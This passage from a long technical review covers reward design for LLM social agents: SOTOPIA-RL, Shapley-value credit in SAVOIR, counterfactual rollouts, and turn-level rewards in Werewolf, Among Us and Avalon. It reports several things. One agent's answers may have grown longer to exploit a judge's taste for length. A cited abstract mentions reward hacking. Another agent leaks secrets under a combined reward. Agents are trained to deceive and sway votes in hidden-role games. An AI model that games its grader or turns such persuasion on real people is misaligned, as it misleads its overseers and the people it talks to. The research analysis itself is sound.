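| The same for every utterance | 5.61 |
| The whole score for one decisive utterance, nothing for the rest | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to 1 | 6.74 |
| Independent shares from 0 to 1 | 7.21 |
| Imitation only, no reward | 6.76 |

Giving every utterance the same reward made the agent worse than imitation did, and only the independent shares made it clearly better.

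Showing the judge the full transcript mattered even more. The agent trained on all three scales scored 7.81 when the judge labeled each utterance with the full transcript, but 6.69, slightly below imitation, when the judge saw only the preceding conversation. Seeing the buyer's answer apparently helps a judge a good deal in assessing an offer. Finer ratings didn't help. An agent trained with a 10-point scale scored 6.44, compared with 6.74 for a 3-point scale.

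### Did the relationship score cost points?

The relationship score stands in for a preference signal here, because it measures how the conversation left things between the two characters. If it conflicted with the goal, an agent trained on it should achieve less. Yu and colleagues trained agents on each scale separately and on all three:

| Training reward | Goal completion | Relationship | Secrets kept | Average of all seven scales |
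|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 3.16 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 3.49 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | −0.01 | 3.60 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 3.61 |
| All three | 7.81 | 3.41 | −0.26 | 3.80 |

An agent trained only to improve the relationship achieved its goals as well as one trained only to achieve them, and it had a better relationship with its partner afterward. Training on all three scales (goal, relationship and knowledge) raised goal completion by another 0.60. Yu and colleagues did not test goal and relationship without knowledge, so the relationship score's share of that gain is unknown.

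The lack of conflict may be specific to these conversations. Many SOTOPIA scenes have a solution that suits both characters, and the partner had learned to copy GPT-4o, which is usually agreeable. A buyer who wants the lowest price might not pay more just because the seller is pleasant.

The combined reward left out the scale for keeping secrets, and performance on that scale got worse. On the full set, the score fell from −0.06 with the goal reward to −0.61 with the combined reward, where 0 means that no secrets came out. An agent that tries to build rapport and exchange information will probably say more than it should. The average of the seven scales still rose, so a developer who watched only the average would miss the leak. In a game like Avalon, leaking a secret can lose the game.

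The gain was much smaller in human ratings than in GPT-4o's. Four annotators rated 28 conversations per method without knowing which agent they were reading, and two annotators rated each conversation.

| Agent | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal reward | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| All three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Adding relationship and knowledge raised the average rating by 0.60 when GPT-4o was the rater and by 0.09 when people were. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points across conversations, the difference between two averages of 28 ratings each has a standard error of about 0.5, so the human ratings are consistent with either no gain or a gain of 0.60.

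Two other tests in the paper also leave the benefit of combining the scales uncertain. In the first, Yu and colleagues doubled each of the three weights in turn. The resulting agents scored between 7.05 and 7.41, below the 7.81 for equal weights, and adding believability as a fourth scale lowered the score to 6.30. Small changes of weight should not make every agent worse unless training is unstable or 7.81 was partly luck, and the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs. In the second test, the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of several replies from the imitation agent, without further training. The combined model reached 6.85 and the goal-only model 6.97, so this test gives little support to the explanation that combining the scales produces a better reward model.

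In cooperative or mixed conversations, rewarding good relations is unlikely to hurt the game result, but there is only weak evidence that the two help each other. Developers who use this reward also need a separate check on what the agent reveals.

### Dividing the result with Shapley values

The shares of credit that a judge assigns follow no verifiable rule. Feng and colleagues replace them with Shapley values, which economists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. In SAVOIR, the members are the agent's utterances, and *v*(*S*) is the value of a conversation that contains only the utterances in the set *S*. The calculation adds the utterances one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one changes the value. An utterance's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all orders.

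Suppose an agent makes a friendly remark and then an offer. The remark alone is worth 0, the same as an empty conversation. The offer alone is worth 0.4, and both together are worth 1.0.

| Order | Rapport adds | Offer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport first | 0 | 1.0 |
| Offer first | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Testing each utterance alone would give rapport no credit. Removing each one from the full conversation would give rapport 0.6 and the offer 1.0, for a total of 1.6 when there is only 1.0 to divide. The Shapley values add up to exactly 1.0.

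For *n* utterances, with *N* now standing for the set of all of them, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the utterances in *S* come before utterance *i*. The result always adds up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), gives equal credit for equal contributions, and gives none to an utterance that never changes the value. But these guarantees concern the division only. If the values of the partial conversations are wrong, the Shapley values divide the wrong amount fairly.

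### What a partial conversation is worth

To estimate *v*(*S*), SAVOIR deletes the agent's utterances outside *S*, along with the partner's replies to them. Models of the agent and the partner then continue the shortened conversation to the end, twice. A judge scores both endings, weighting the goal at 0.5, the relationship at 0.3 and knowledge at 0.2, and the average of the two scores is the estimate. Unlike a judge who reads a finished transcript to assess what an utterance did, this method estimates what usually follows it.

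The shortened conversations keep the partner's remaining replies unchanged, which causes two problems. If the agent's opening joke put the buyer in a good mood, the buyer's later replies stay friendly even when the joke is deleted, so the value hardly falls and the joke gets too little credit. A reply may also refer to an offer that has been deleted.

The second problem is that the simulated agent can still make the missing offer after the cut. "Rapport alone" therefore means rapport followed by whatever the agent usually does next, which may well include an offer. In the paper's example, a negotiation over whether to finish a video game or prepare a speech, the empty conversation has a value of 5.0 and the full one 8.0, so only 3.0 points are left to divide among four utterances.

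Another obstacle is the amount of computation, since a conversation with 16 utterances by the agent has 65,536 possible subsets. SAVOIR therefore approximates the Shapley values with a method called KernelSHAP. It samples at most 200 subsets, favouring those with very few or nearly all of the utterances, and fits a weighted regression that predicts a subset's value by adding up a number for each utterance it contains. Those numbers are the approximate Shapley values.

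Feng and colleagues report 98 subsets and about 196 simulated endings for a conversation with 16 utterances, but their formula, 12*n* + 2, gives 194 subsets and 388 endings. It gives 98 subsets for eight utterances. They estimate that labelling 7,500 conversations takes 20 hours on two GPUs. SOTOPIA-RL's judge reads each conversation only a few times. Both methods do this work once, before the agent's training, so neither slows the finished agent.

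The final step brings back the normalisation problem. In the paper's example, SAVOIR rescales four Shapley values within a single conversation, from 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 to 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The rescaled scores don't preserve the total, and the weakest utterance always gets 0. In the example with rapport and an offer, the rewards would become 0 and 10, which erases the credit that the Shapley calculation gave to rapport. If Feng and colleagues rescaled all their training data this way, their reward model could not learn from the scores whether a conversation had gone well overall. Rescaling over the whole training set would avoid this problem.

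### What SAVOIR's experiments found

Feng and colleagues started from the same base model and published conversations as SOTOPIA-RL. They say they reran SOTOPIA-RL for comparison. The last column shows the results Yu and colleagues published.

| Test | SAVOIR | SOTOPIA-RL according to Feng and colleagues | SOTOPIA-RL according to Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set, GPT-4o as partner | 7.18 | 6.68 | 7.17 |
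| Full set, GPT-4o as partner | 8.42 | 8.31 | 8.31 |
| Hard set, self-play | 7.93 | 7.81 | 7.81 (imitation-trained partner) |
| Full set, self-play | 8.43 | 7.80 | 8.57 (imitation-trained partner) |

The headline gain of 7.5% comes from the first row, and it nearly disappears when measured against the published 7.17. The 7.80 in the fourth row may come from the wrong row of the earlier paper, because both it and the accompanying average over the seven scales equal the published results for imitation alone. The comparison therefore does not establish that SAVOIR beats SOTOPIA-RL.

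Feng and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on the hard set, with GPT-4o as partner. The method scored 6.89 with only simulated endings, 6.96 with only Shapley values, and 7.18 with both. Part of the gap to SOTOPIA-RL comes from how the three scales are weighted, since SAVOIR scored only 6.98 when it weighted them equally, as SOTOPIA-RL does.

The version without simulated endings is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, it uses the final outcome as the value of a partial conversation. If every subset except the empty one had that value, every utterance would get an equal share. Equal rewards had made Yu and colleagues' agent worse than imitation. The researchers must have done something else, but it isn't clear from the description what they did.

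Five expert annotators compared how the SAVOIR and SOTOPIA-RL reward models divided credit in 14 scenarios. They found SAVOIR's division fairer in 67% of comparisons and SOTOPIA-RL's in 16%. They also rated SAVOIR's replies as more strategic, at 4.06 against 3.41 on a five-point scale, with moderate agreement among themselves. These judgments are the best evidence for the method because they don't depend on GPT-4o's scores, but they don't show which utterances changed the outcome.

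SAVOIR's lead over SOTOPIA-RL was smaller with stronger partners. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAVOIR scored 6.64 and SOTOPIA-RL scored 6.54. SAVOIR's score with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 11% lower than with Claude, and its score with Gemini 3 Pro was 18% lower.

### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Yu and colleagues support their shares by showing that judges agree. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B ranked utterances similarly, with Spearman correlations above 0.7. Four people also rated the utterances in 20 conversations, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77 and with one another's at 0.72 to 0.93.

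Correlation between judges shows that their ratings are consistent, but the judges can all be wrong about what caused the result. Suppose a buyer has already decided to pay up to $95. The seller tells a moving story about the chair and asks for $90, and the buyer agrees. Every judge credits the story because it sounds persuasive and came just before the agreement. Their ratings correlate perfectly, but the buyer would have paid $90 without the story.

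Some of the agreement between models also comes from the instructions. Yu and colleagues instruct the judge to give the highest rating to the utterance most relevant to the goal, usually only one, and to rate anything said after the goal is achieved no higher than 1. Models that follow these rules will give similar ratings even if the rules do a poor job of identifying which utterances helped achieve the goal.

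The training results are better evidence, since random shares would be unlikely to have raised goal completion from 6.76 to 7.21. They show that the shares are useful on average, but a judge could produce the same improvement by favouring clear, relevant offers, without tracing how any utterance affected the result.

### Replacing one utterance and playing on

Branching, which can check a critic, can also test a judge's shares. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use it to train agents that repair software. At up to four points in each attempt, the system restores the earlier state of the files, has the agent choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The advantage of the original action is the difference between the two results:

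$$\hat A_t=R(\tau)-R(\tilde\tau_t)$$

where τ is the original attempt and τ̃ₜ is the one with a different action at step *t*. For a fixed step, the average of this difference is *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected result after the original action, minus the expected result after the alternatives. It therefore depends on which alternatives the agent tries.

With equal running time, the method solved 41.7% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 36.7% for GRPO. In the full-length runs, it used 321 GPU-hours, while GRPO used 188. Li and colleagues could restore the files exactly, and they excluded tasks that gave inconsistent results when repeated.

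A simulated partner's replies vary, so a developer who audits a judge needs several endings for each message:

1. Pick 50 utterances that the judge rated as decisive and 50 that it rated as unimportant, at similar points in their conversations.
2. For each one, have the agent write a different message from the same history.
3. Play ten endings after the original message and ten after the replacement, with fresh replies from the partner each time.
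4. Subtract the average result after the replacement from the average after the original, and compare these effects between the two groups.

If results vary by 2 points from one ending to the next, chance alone gives the difference between the groups a standard error of about 0.18, and real variation between utterances adds to it. If the utterances the judge rated decisive raise the goal score by 0.8 on average and those it rated unimportant raise it by 0.1, the judge's shares track real effects. If both groups raise it by 0.4, the shares don't show which utterances had more effect on the score.

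The original message needs new endings too. The judge saw how the original conversation ended, and if that ending was lucky, the luck raised the shares the judge assigned. Reusing that ending to measure the message's effect would count the luck again and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

The agent must also be able to change its later messages. Otherwise, it may thank the buyer for accepting an offer that it never made in the new version. The test then measures how much the choice of message mattered, given the agent's ability to recover. An offer can be essential to a sale and still show no effect if the agent would otherwise have made the same offer a turn later. This is the right result for training, because the agent gains nothing from learning to do what it does anyway.

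This audit uses 2,000 partial conversations. If a program can compute the game's score, such as the value of a deal, the audit should use that score. Otherwise, whether the judge's explanations count as right depends on the judge's preferences. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues report such a test. SAVOIR's simulated endings are the closest to one, but they are not a clean replacement because of the partner's old replies.

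### When the judge that trains the agent also grades it

In SOTOPIA-RL, GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, scored them, assigned each utterance its share of the conversation's score, and graded the finished agent. An agent trained this way may learn to produce whatever GPT-4o rates highly. To rule this out, Yu and colleagues had four other models grade the same kind of test. The agent trained on the combined reward outscored the one trained on the goal reward by 0.60 when GPT-4o graded and by 0.56 to 0.90 when the other models did, so it had not merely learned to satisfy one grader.

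However, different language models can favour the same kinds of answers. The agent trained on all three scales wrote 77 words per utterance, against 52 for the agent trained on the goal reward and 37 for the one trained by imitation, and its conversations ran to almost 20 turns. Yu and colleagues interpret this as engagement. It could equally mean that the agent learned to exploit a weakness in the judge, since model judges tend to favour long answers. A developer can test this by shortening the agent's messages without changing their content and having the judge score the conversations again.

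The results are less reassuring when the partner changes than when the judge changes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as partner, the agent trained on the combined reward scored only 0.10 higher than the one trained on the goal reward, and its average over all seven scales was lower than that of the agent trained by imitation.

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested SOTOPIA-RL with newer partners. On 259 scenarios, SOTOPIA-RL achieved an average of 48.6% of its goals across four partners, compared with 47.4% for imitation. It led imitation by 2.3 percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B as partner but trailed by 0.9 with the larger Qwen3.5-35B. SOTOPIA-RL also improved the relationship less than imitation did (26.0 against 29.2), although the relationship was part of its reward. These results come from the developers of a rival method, but they suggest that SOTOPIA-RL's advantage over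 imitation is small and depends on the partner.

Wang and colleagues blame single-turn training, which ignores how one message changes the rest of the conversation. Their method trains on whole conversations. After each turn, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship, and checks the message against them. Rapport counts more early in the conversation, and the goal counts more in the middle. On the 259 scenarios, the same base model achieved 52.3% of its goals and a relationship score of 35.8. The method changes both the reward and the training, so the comparison cannot show which change helped.

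A newer judge does not remove the problem. *One Model, All Roles* also trained Qwen2.5-7B in SOTOPIA, with GPT-5 scoring every participant on all seven scales at the end of each conversation. Its abstract lists practical difficulties that include reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score should measure.

A developer who uses a judge to assign credit should therefore take the final result from another source, either the game's score or, if the rules don't provide one, people who talk to the agent themselves. Even Yu and colleagues' annotators, who only read transcripts, found far less improvement than the judge did.

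## Using votes, role guesses and other game events as rewards

Hidden-identity games can provide feedback on single turns without a judge. The program running a Werewolf game records every role, secret action and vote. It can immediately check a villager's guess about the werewolves and count how many players change their votes after a speech. If developers use these events as rewards, an agent gets credit for a correct accusation even when its team loses.

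A program scores role guesses by a fixed rule, so they resemble the outcome reward. Votes are closer to a preference signal because they record how other players responded to what the agent said. But in most training so far, those players have been language models, so their votes show what persuades models rather than people.

Earlier Werewolf agents left the language model untrained. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a language model guessed the hidden roles and proposed several statements or votes, and a small separate network learned which proposal to pick. The researchers had noticed that GPT-4, in 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, correctly reasoned every time that it should choose at random, but still favoured rock. The network can correct such a bias, but only by choosing among the language model's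 proposals.

### Labelling single turns in MaKTO

*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model directly. Its agent, MaKTO, plays a nine-player version of Werewolf with three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Guard. The Witch has one potion that saves the werewolves' victim and one that kills a player. The Guard protects one player each night. The werewolves win by eliminating either all the ordinary villagers or all the villagers with special roles.

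Training began by having two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, imitate human players. Seventeen experienced players recorded 331 games and wrote down their reasons for each action, speech and vote. Before each speech, the model writes a short plan for which role to present, what to claim about each of the other players and whom to urge the group to vote out.

The imitation models then played new games with a mixed pool of models, which included GPT-4o and several fine-tuned open models, in randomly assigned roles. Ye and colleagues labelled single turns from these games as good or bad. These are the main rules:

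| Turn | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Night action | The Seer finds a werewolf. The Witch saves the first night's victim. | The Witch saves nobody on the first night, or later poisons a villager. The Guard protects a werewolf. |
| Vote | A villager votes for a werewolf, and the werewolf goes out. | A villager helps to vote out another villager, abstains, or votes differently from the real Seer. |
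| Speech, by its effect on votes | A werewolf survives the vote. An ordinary villager gets no votes. | The group votes the speaker out. More than half of the villagers vote against the Seer. |
| Speech, by fact-check | GPT-4o finds no conflict with observable facts. | GPT-4o finds a conflict. |

Some of these rules use information the player didn't have. A villager doesn't know who the real Seer is, so a reasonable vote can get a bad label. Over many games, the rule can still teach the model how real Seers tend to speak. The fact-check covers only what players can observe, such as who died, so a werewolf can presumably claim to be a villager and still pass it.

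### Learning from good and bad examples that don't come in pairs

The rules labelled about 12,000 turns as good and 8,000 as bad. Many preference-training methods need two replies to the same message, one better than the other, but the same situation rarely occurs twice in a game. Ye and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single replies labelled good or bad.

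KTO first measures how much more likely a reply has become than under the reference policy, which is normally the model as it was before this stage of training:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It compares this number with *z*₀, the average KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy. The value of a reply is

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the reply is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the reply is bad}\end{cases}$$

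and training minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

where λ_y is λ_D for a good reply and λ_U for a bad one. β controls how sharply the value responds to a change in probability.

Ye and colleagues set λ_D to 0.7 and λ_U to 1. With those weights, if β is 1 and *z*₀ is 0.2, a good speech has a loss of 0.38 when its probability hasn't changed and 0.27 when its probability has doubled. A bad speech has a loss of 0.45 when its probability hasn't changed, 0.29 when it has halved and 0.62 when it has doubled. With 12,000 good turns at a weight of 0.7 and 8,000 bad ones at a weight of 1, the two kinds have almost equal total influence.

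The function σ flattens at both ends, so a reply has little effect on training once its probability has moved a long way in either direction. This is useful when some labels are wrong, because a wrongly labelled speech has only a small effect on the update if its probability has moved far in the direction opposite to its label.

### How MaKTO performed

The 72-billion-parameter agent played 100 games against each rival, half as the villagers and half as the werewolves.

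| Opponent | MaKTO's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% |
| Imitation only, 72 billion parameters | 58% |
| Mix, an agent with separate networks for decisions and speech | 53% |
| Imitation only, 14 billion parameters | 51% |

Ye and colleagues report an average win rate of 61% for MaKTO. That figure includes 50% for MaKTO against itself, and without it the average is 63%. MaKTO's leads over Mix and the smaller imitation model could easily be due to chance.

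Fourteen people who had each played more than 1,000 games of Werewolf also tested MaKTO. MaKTO won 12 of 20 games against all-human teams, five of ten as the villagers and seven of ten as the werewolves. In 30 more games with mixed teams of people and models, it won 61.8% of the games it played, while the human average was 54%.

The people also judged whether each of the other players was human or an AI. They were right about MaKTO 48.9% of the time, the imitation-only model 53.0% of the time and GPT-4o 76.6% of the time, so most of MaKTO's resemblance to human players came from copying the experts. Training on the labelled turns made the agent stronger without making it easier to spot. This is encouraging because outcome training can pull an agent's language away from that of human players.

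MaKTO's advantage was smaller in a version of the game it had not trained on, where the Guard was replaced by a Hunter, who may shoot another player on leaving the game. MaKTO's average win rate was 56.3% and GPT-4o's was 56.0%, and GPT-4o won 54% of the games between them. MaKTO still did better than the imitation model of the same size, which averaged 50.7%.

### Which parts of the method mattered

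Training on the labels changed the behaviour they described. Against GPT-4o as the werewolves, the Witch saved the first night's victim in 58% of games after imitation training alone and in every game after MaKTO training. The share of games in which the Witch poisoned a werewolf rose from 48% to 72%, and the share of villagers' votes that went to werewolves rose from 66.3% to 72.7%.

Ye and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using the 14-billion-parameter model. The win rates below are averages over several opponents.

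| Change | Full method | With the change | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every turn by whether the team won | 54.5% | 45.8% | 49.6% |
| Collect games only from self-play | 53.4% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| Label the recorded human games and play no new ones | 53.4% | 37.4% | 49.9% |

Labelling turns by the final result made the agent worse than imitation alone. This is the most direct evidence that event labels help, because the result-labelled and event-labelled agents both learned from single turns with KTO and differed in how those turns were labelled. The self-play agent won 62% of its games against the imitation model, which it had practised against, but only 44% against GPT-4o and 29% against Mix.

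The bad examples may also have helped. A 72-billion-parameter model that only imitated good turns won 48% of its games against GPT-4o, while MaKTO won 65%. The imitation model also won 47% of its games against MaKTO. But its good turns came from the human recordings instead of new games, so the two models differed in the source of their good turns as well as in whether they learned from bad ones.

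### Rewarding a message for changing other players' beliefs

A vote comes after everyone has spoken, so it does not show which speech mattered. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by polling players between messages in a text version of Among Us. In the game, crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks while one hidden imposter tries to kill them. A player who finds a body can report it, and everyone still alive then speaks twice, in random order, before voting to eject someone.

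The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish all their tasks. A team can win without saying anything useful, so the final result is a poor measure of the quality of the discussion.

Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every crewmate whom they would vote for at that moment. The answers don't affect the game. The speaker's reward depends on how the message changed the other crewmates' belief in the true imposter's guilt. In a simple version, with *p*ₖ for the probability that crewmate *k* would vote for the imposter and *K* other crewmates, the reward is

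$$r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k^{\text{after}}-p_k^{\text{before}}\big)$$

Suppose two crewmates assign probabilities of 0.25 and 0.30 to the real impostor, and a message raises these to 0.55 and 0.40. The speaker earns 0.20, the average increase. If the next speaker repeats the accusation and nobody's belief changes, that speaker earns nothing. An accusation against an innocent player lowers the probabilities and earns a negative reward.

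The reward works only if the listeners respond sensibly. Speakers get no reward if listeners ignore every message, and they get as much for a lucky guess as for real evidence if listeners believe every accusation. Sarkar and colleagues therefore also trained the crewmates to predict the true imposter after each message. Since the imposter speaks too, this gives crewmates a reason to distrust baseless claims.

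The trained crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times their size. They learned to accuse suspects directly and give evidence. Sarkar and colleagues used no human games, so this shows that a language model can learn useful discussion from game events alone.

The method is harder to use with people. A program can read the probability of each vote from a language model, but it would have to interrupt people after every message to ask how likely they are to vote for each player. The reward also depends only on whether the message points to the right player, so a crewmate who falsely claims to have seen Green beside the body earns the full reward if Green is the imposter.

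### Training on wins alone in six games

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain more broadly why wins are a poor training signal in these games. They trained a model to play one seat while fixed models played the others. The trained model's role changed from game to game, and its reward was 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

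| Game | Main source of evidence | Average reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | Elections and policies | Ended at 0.63, with a mean of 0.61 |
| Avalon | Teams, votes and missions | Rose from 0.23 to 0.39, with a mean of 0.25 |
| Werewolf | Accusations, votes and deaths | Reached 0.88, then ended at 0.38 |
| One Night Werewolf | A single round of discussion and voting | Ended near its starting point, with a mean of 0.52 |
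| Spyfall | Questions and answers | Ended at 0.50, with a mean of 0.40 |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | Clues | Reached 0.75, then ended at 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues call Secret Hitler the clearest success, but its final value of 0.63 is barely above the whole-run mean of 0.61, which is weak evidence of learning. Some of the swings in the other games probably came from the agent drawing easier or harder roles.

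The researchers then kept the agent in one Avalon role throughout training. It still did not improve steadily as Merlin, an ordinary good player or an ordinary evil player. As the Assassin, it improved clearly and its messages became much shorter. It learned to agree briefly during discussions and missions, then concentrate on guessing who Merlin was.

The Assassin's result depends heavily on that one guess, so a reward for winning is almost a reward for guessing correctly. The other roles win or lose through dozens of statements and votes. The Assassin also shows a risk for developers who want an agent that people enjoy playing with. It earned more reward by contributing less to the conversation, and the reward included nothing for being enjoyable to play with.

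### Separate rewards for reading and for influence

Zhang and colleagues divided social skill into two parts. Reading means working out the other players' hidden roles, and influence means changing what those players do. The reading reward averages the scores of the agent's role guesses:

$$R_{\text{read}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,t)\in E} m\big(b_{i,t},z_t\big)$$

Here *E* is the set of moments at which the program prompts for a guess, *b* is the guess of player *i* at time *t*, *z* is the correct answer, and *m* is the score. For a list of suspects, *m* is the F1 score. If players 2, 5 and 8 are the werewolves and the agent names 2, 5 and 6, two thirds of its guesses are right and it has found two thirds of the werewolves, so the score is 0.67.

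The agents learned this skill quite reliably. In Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B went from 55% to 78% accuracy in judging which side each player was on, and three other models gained 6 to 11 percentage points. In Werewolf, all five models improved, by 9 to 21 points. Four repeated runs of the Werewolf task also improved, by 15 to 36 points. The gains were largest late in the game, when the agent had seen more votes and statements. On the third day of a Werewolf game, the F1 score rose from 0.34 to 0.75.

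The DeepSeek-7B curve for Avalon should not count as evidence yet. Zhang and colleagues call it a placeholder because in early runs the model got better at finding evil players but worse at recognising good ones, and a new run was still under way.

The researchers set up two tasks for influence. In One Night Werewolf, the agent played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and helps them win. The Minion picked an innocent player and earned a reward if the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. In Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team before and after reading the agent's message, and the agent earned a reward for moving the votes in the direction it wanted. The paper gives the gains in per cent, apparently meaning percentage points.

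| Model | More votes for the Minion's target | More team votes with the wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 10.6 |

The second task is the better measure of influence, because the first vote shows what the players would have done without the message. In the Minion task, an innocent player might have attracted votes without the message. Some of the gains in that task also came with longer messages. Qwen2.5-7B wrote more in all four of its repeated runs.

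Persuasion can do harm when a player misjudges the others' roles. In Werewolf, a player who persuades the village to vote for the wrong person helps the werewolves. In a test without any training, Zhang and colleagues added instructions to the prompts of the players on the good side. Qwen3-4B's side won 21% of its games with no extra instructions, 30% when each player had to write down its beliefs about the roles, and 12% when each player only had to plan how to sway the others. With both instructions, it won 34%.

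### Full games with the win left out of the reward

Next, Zhang and colleagues trained one model to play every seat on one side at the same time. The reward combined reading and influence with other events:

$$R=\lambda_{\text{read}}R_{\text{read}}+\lambda_{\text{inf}}R_{\text{inf}}+\lambda_{\text{aux}}R_{\text{aux}}-\lambda_{\text{fmt}}P_{\text{fmt}}-\lambda_{\text{leak}}P_{\text{leak}}$$

*R*_aux rewards events such as voting out an opponent or protecting a teammate. *P*_fmt penalises answers that the program can't parse, and *P*_leak penalises revealing private team knowledge in public. The λs are weights, but the paper doesn't give their values. The researchers recorded wins but did not reward them.

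The side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player game, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. The nine-player agents then played 100 games as the villagers against each of nine models. They won 96% of games against Qwen3-4B, 94% against the much larger Qwen3.7-Max and 72% against Kimi-K2.5, the hardest opponent.

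These are large gains, and they held up against unfamiliar opponents, but three details make them less impressive than they look.

First, the win rate was not fully independent of the reward. Villagers win Werewolf by voting out the werewolves, and *R*_aux rewards voting out an opponent, so an agent that earns this reward often enough wins the game. The test would have been stricter if the reward had covered only role guesses and changes in votes.

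Some of the improvement may also come from learning to answer in the right format. In six-player Werewolf, the reading score started near 0.05. A villager who picked one of the other five players at random would find a lone werewolf 20% of the time, so the untrained model probably failed to give usable guesses in many games.

Finally, all the villagers were copies of one model, so when a villager's message changed votes, they were mostly the votes of its own copies. Training this way can produce habits that only copies share. Zhang and colleagues varied the opponents but not the teammates, so their results don't show how well these agents would persuade an unfamiliar model or a person on their own side.

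The reading scores against the nine opponents, 0.52 to 0.64, are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If three of the nine players are werewolves, a villager who names all eight others gets an F1 score of 0.55. The agents may not have done this, and their win rates suggest they knew more about the roles, but the scores alone can't rule it out. A developer can prevent this by asking for exactly three names.

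### Who rated the trained agents

Zhang and colleagues also had raters score complete nine-player games from 1 to 5. The model had played some of the games before training and some after, and the raters didn't know which were which. They saw all the roles, the discussion, the votes and the villagers' private notes.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
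| Reading of roles | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Correct strategy | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

Human-like play improved the least, and the gain was not statistically significant in the matched comparisons (P = 0.067). The trained agents still repeated accusations, changed their suspicions abruptly and wrote in a mechanical style. Even the improved scores were below the middle of the scale.

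It is unclear how many of the ratings came from people. Zhang and colleagues state that invited human participants gave all 178, or 89 for each version. But they describe 74 matched pairs of games, which account for 148 ratings, as a "scalable evaluation", and they mention an "evaluator model family". They also repeat the analysis without the games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, to rule out an effect of "overlap between the scalable evaluator and one of the opponent conditions". That check would make little sense if people had rated every pair.

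A language model may therefore have rated the 74 pairs, which would leave about 30 ratings from people. The P value also comes from those 74 pairs. Until Zhang and colleagues clarify this, the scores are better treated as a mix of human and model ratings than as evidence of what people prefer.

Human ratings have limits too. The raters could tell which side had won, which may have made the winners' reasoning look more convincing, even though the raters were told not to reward a win for its own sake. They also read the games without playing in them, and a villager who seems strategic on paper could be tiresome to play with.

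### When a vote gives the wrong verdict

A player voted out of the game may have spoken well. Ye and colleagues print a game in which MaKTO played the villagers against human werewolves, and it shows how much a speech's label depends on the game event used to assign it. The Seer spoke first on the first day, saying briefly that it was the Seer and that Player 9 was good. A human werewolf then gave a longer speech, also claiming to be the Seer, and the group voted out the real Seer by six votes to three.

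MaKTO's rules would apparently label the Seer's speech as bad because the group voted the Seer out, although labeling by game result would make it good because the villagers recovered and won. The fact-check might have flagged an error in the speech. According to the game record, the Seer had checked Player 8, not Player 9, so part of the speech was false unless the record is wrong. None of the other villagers could know that. The Witch voted against the Seer because the speech was short and gave no instructions to the Witch and the Guard.

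Training on votes like these rewards an agent for what voters notice, which may be length and confidence. This is partly useful, since a Seer who can't convince anyone is little help to the village. But if voters mistake length and confidence for good arguments, the agent may learn to give longer speeches without better arguments.

Such errors matter only if they do not average out. Suppose the village votes out 20% of the villagers who speak well and 40% of those who speak badly. Many good speeches then get a bad label, but training still favours good speech. Now suppose the werewolves vote together against the most convincing villager, raising the share of good speakers voted out to 50%. Training then favours bad speech, and collecting more games only reinforces this.

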